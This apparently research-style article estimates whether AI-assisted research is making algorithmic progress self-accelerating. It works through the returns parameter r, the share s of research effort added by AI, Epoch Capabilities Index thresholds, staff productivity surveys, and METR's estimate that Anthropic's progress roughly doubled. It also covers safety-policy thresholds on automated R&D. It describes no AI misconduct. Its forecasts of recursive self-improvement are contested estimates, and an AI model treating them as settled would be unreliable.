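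The second model adds what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, in which better methods make AI systems more capable and those systems help find better methods. The loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. If 1 percent more efficiency makes AI systems 2 percent more capable, and each percent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Progress accelerates if the two loops' combined strength is above 1.

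The core loop can weaken if research runs into bottlenecks, for example because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvement can never make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a growth spurt. They think AI will probably improve first at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimizing algorithms. AI research could then accelerate without faster growth in the wider economy.

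Other feedback loops add to the total feedback strength. For example, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data. This could bring the total above 1 even if the core loop is too weak to do so alone, but it works more slowly, and Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calculation.

An appendix separates efficiency in running AI systems from efficiency in training them. When AI systems take less computing power to run, a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, which creates another feedback loop. This loop seems weak at present. When METR had AI agents speed up the NanoGPT training run, the agents found some gains cheaply but achieved little more once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Human work on the same task cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from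 a single run.

### The same condition in terms of r

Multiplying the Jones law by A gives

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I^λ

With research effort fixed, the elasticity of progress with respect to efficiency is 1 − β. It exceeds 1 only if β is negative, which would mean that proportional gains get easier as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues say that software does not meet this basic condition, citing Erdil and colleagues and Eth and Davidson. Both cited studies report some values of r above 1, which is consistent with this claim because the basic condition leaves out the feedback that arises once AI automates the research. Eth and Davidson ask whether that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

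Fully automated labor grows in proportion to A, so it adds λ to the elasticity. The total, 1 − β + λ, exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when r exceeds 1. With the exponents Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, the elasticity is 0.52 if the number of tests stays fixed and 0.92 if it grows in proportion to efficiency. For computer vision, with r at 1.44 and λ at 1, the two figures are 0.31 and 1.31. Progress could therefore accelerate only in vision, and only with automated labor.

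AI companies in 2026 are somewhere between these two cases. Let s be the percentage by which AI's help raises total research effort when efficiency rises by 1 percent. It is 0 if AI does no research, and 1 if AI does all of it and nothing else limits effort. The core loop then adds λs, and the condition for acceleration becomes

r × s > 1

In Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute, for example, AI does all the labor, but s is only 0.33 because labor has a third of the weight in research effort.

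### A threshold of 15 percent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They assume that efficiency triples every year, as in the 2024 estimate for language models, and that staff and experiment compute triple as well. They also report, without citing a source, that the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss has fallen 700-fold since 2019, but they don't use this figure in their estimate. The growth rate it implies, 0.94, would lower r to 0.85.

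To find s, they need to know how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises, and how much research effort the extra capability adds. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on the common benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. Across models, doubling training compute raises the ECI by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises it by the same amount.

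With r at 1, AI's help has to double research effort every time efficiency doubles. Efficiency doubles every 4.5 ECI points, so effort must grow at a rate of about 15 percent per point.

The estimate of the actual rate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a doubling every 8 points, or about 9 percent per point. This makes s about 0.56, and since r is 1, r × s is also about 0.56.

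The following table recalculates this result with other assumptions.

| Change to the calculation | r | Effort added per ECI point | r × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 9% | 1.18 |
| AI's help raises only labor, with a weight of one third | 1.0 | 3% | 0.19 |
| Both of these changes | 2.1 | 3% | 0.39 |
| AI only doubles productivity | 1.0 | 4% | 0.28 |

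The tenfold rate is Ho's best guess from his 2026 review. Cunningham and colleagues list it but don't use it, and changing only that rate would reverse their conclusion. But they also think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that labor accounts for only part of research. Adjusting for labor's limited share brings the result back below 1 even at the tenfold rate. The last row uses a twofold gain, the top of the 1.4- to twofold range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

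Another way to estimate the effect is from spending shares, which Ho and Whitfill used as elasticities for staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If AI researchers account for 5 percent of research spending, a point adds 0.75 to 1.5 percent to research effort, far less than 9 percent. For a point to add 15 percent, AI researchers would have to account for at least half of research spending.

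Companies don't publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, so it could still be small.

The assumption that better methods and extra compute raise the ECI equally is also doubtful, because some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found such methods because they were scaling up. Researchers with fixed compute might instead look for methods that work well in small runs, and the historical pattern would then be too pessimistic.

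They believe the loop is strengthening because several signs suggest that newer models contribute more. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. An average since early 2025 could therefore understate the loop's current strength.

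### What a headcount misses

Partial automation also distorts the measurement of r. If AI adds research labor, total research labor grows faster than the number of employees, so dividing efficiency growth by staff growth overstates r. Counting compute for experiments as well doesn't solve the problem, because it still leaves out the work of the AI systems.

Suppose that the effort from people and experiment compute grows at the rate g_X. With AI's help, total effort grows at g_X + s g_A. Under steady growth, g_A is r times that total, which gives

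g_A = r g_X/(1 − r s)

Someone who leaves out the AI labor and divides g_A by g_X therefore gets r/(1 − r s) instead of r.

For example, suppose the true r is 1, s is 0.5, and the effort from people and experiment compute triples every year, a growth rate of 1.1. Efficiency then grows at 2.2, or ninefold a year. Total effort also grows at 2.2, half of it from people and experiment compute and half from AI. The simple ratio, which leaves out AI's effort, is 2.2/1.1, or 2, twice the true r. If r were 2, full automation on fixed hardware would lead to rapid acceleration, but with the true r of 1, progress would at best stay exponential.

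The error is probably small in Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI, which covers 2022 to 2025. If AI made OpenAI's staff 50 percent more productive over those three years, effort grew at 1.20 instead of 1.15, which lowers r from 0.96 to 0.92. The correction could be much larger for 2026.

The formula also implies that AI can greatly speed up research without causing self-sustaining acceleration. In the example, efficiency grows twice as fast as it would without AI's help, but r × s is only 0.5. If λ is 1 and AI begins to help at this strength, the growth rate reaches 1.5 times its old value after one year and 1.8 times after two, then levels off at double. It rises further only if s rises. With s at 0.8, efficiency would eventually grow five times as fast as without AI, and with s at 1 its growth rate would have no upper limit.

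### Code written and research done

Estimating r requires knowing how much research effort AI adds, but the figures companies publish mostly describe code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the constraint. If Anthropic's engineers still write as much code as they used to, an 80 percent share would mean the company produces five times as much in total. But Claude may instead have taken over work they would otherwise have done, with little change in the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more informative figure from Anthropic, that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

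Eight times as much code does not necessarily mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses Anthropic's code output to estimate how much more its researchers achieve. In an extreme case raised in the discussion of his post, researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding stopped taking any time, they could finish only twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the work has changed or that much of the additional code is worth less. One participant describes a product team that now tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

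Anthropic has also tried to measure research directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If people did as much research as before and Claude's projects were equally valuable, a 26 percent share would mean 35 percent more research. The gain is smaller if Claude leads mainly the easier projects.

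Staff surveys give much higher figures. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, the loop would have passed the threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5.

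The polls can't support that conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. If labor has a third of the weight in research, a true 12-fold gain in labor productivity would raise total effort only 2.3-fold.

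### A doubling in the pace of progress

Because AI's contribution is hard to measure, another approach is to look for its effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability improvements. In September 2026, the company still found no sustained doubling. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the rate of progress had not kept rising, and he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

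METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. It estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by no change in the rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

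Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks with clear answers, on which AI may improve faster than it does in research ability generally. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

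METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for why it has lasted. If the 80 percent applies to the increase in pace, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

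Outsiders can't check this attribution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

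If capability growth doubles while compute growth stays the same, efficiency growth must more than double. Suppose training compute kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, a rate of 1.5, and efficiency used to grow at a rate of 1.1, for a combined rate of 2.6. If the combined rate rose 1.9-fold to 4.9, efficiency now grows at a rate of 3.4, or about 30-fold a year. If it rose 1.4-fold, the lower estimate, efficiency now grows at a rate of 2.1, or about eightfold a year.

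If Anthropic's staff and compute grew at 1.15 a year, as OpenAI's did, the simple ratio for the higher estimate is 3.4/1.15, or 3.0. Several combinations of r and s would produce this ratio under steady growth.

| True r | s in 2026 | r × s in 2026 | r × s if AI does all research and nothing else limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

METR's attribution to AI counts against the last row, in which AI contributes nothing. The other two rows have very different implications for full automation, and choosing between them requires knowing how much research effort AI adds. The acceleration is not yet self-sustaining in either row. Naam's observation that progress had not kept speeding up does not settle the matter either, because a constant s would raise the growth rate for a while and then hold it steady.

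Anthropic changed its assessment soon after METR's report. On November 9, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its doubling threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a filing the next day, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

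None of these assessments includes a new value of r. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI researchers. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how the perplexity of its models after the main phase of training had improved over time, which is a step toward the first request. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Converting its improvement into efficiency also requires each model's training compute, and estimating r requires the research effort behind the improvement, including the part done by AI.
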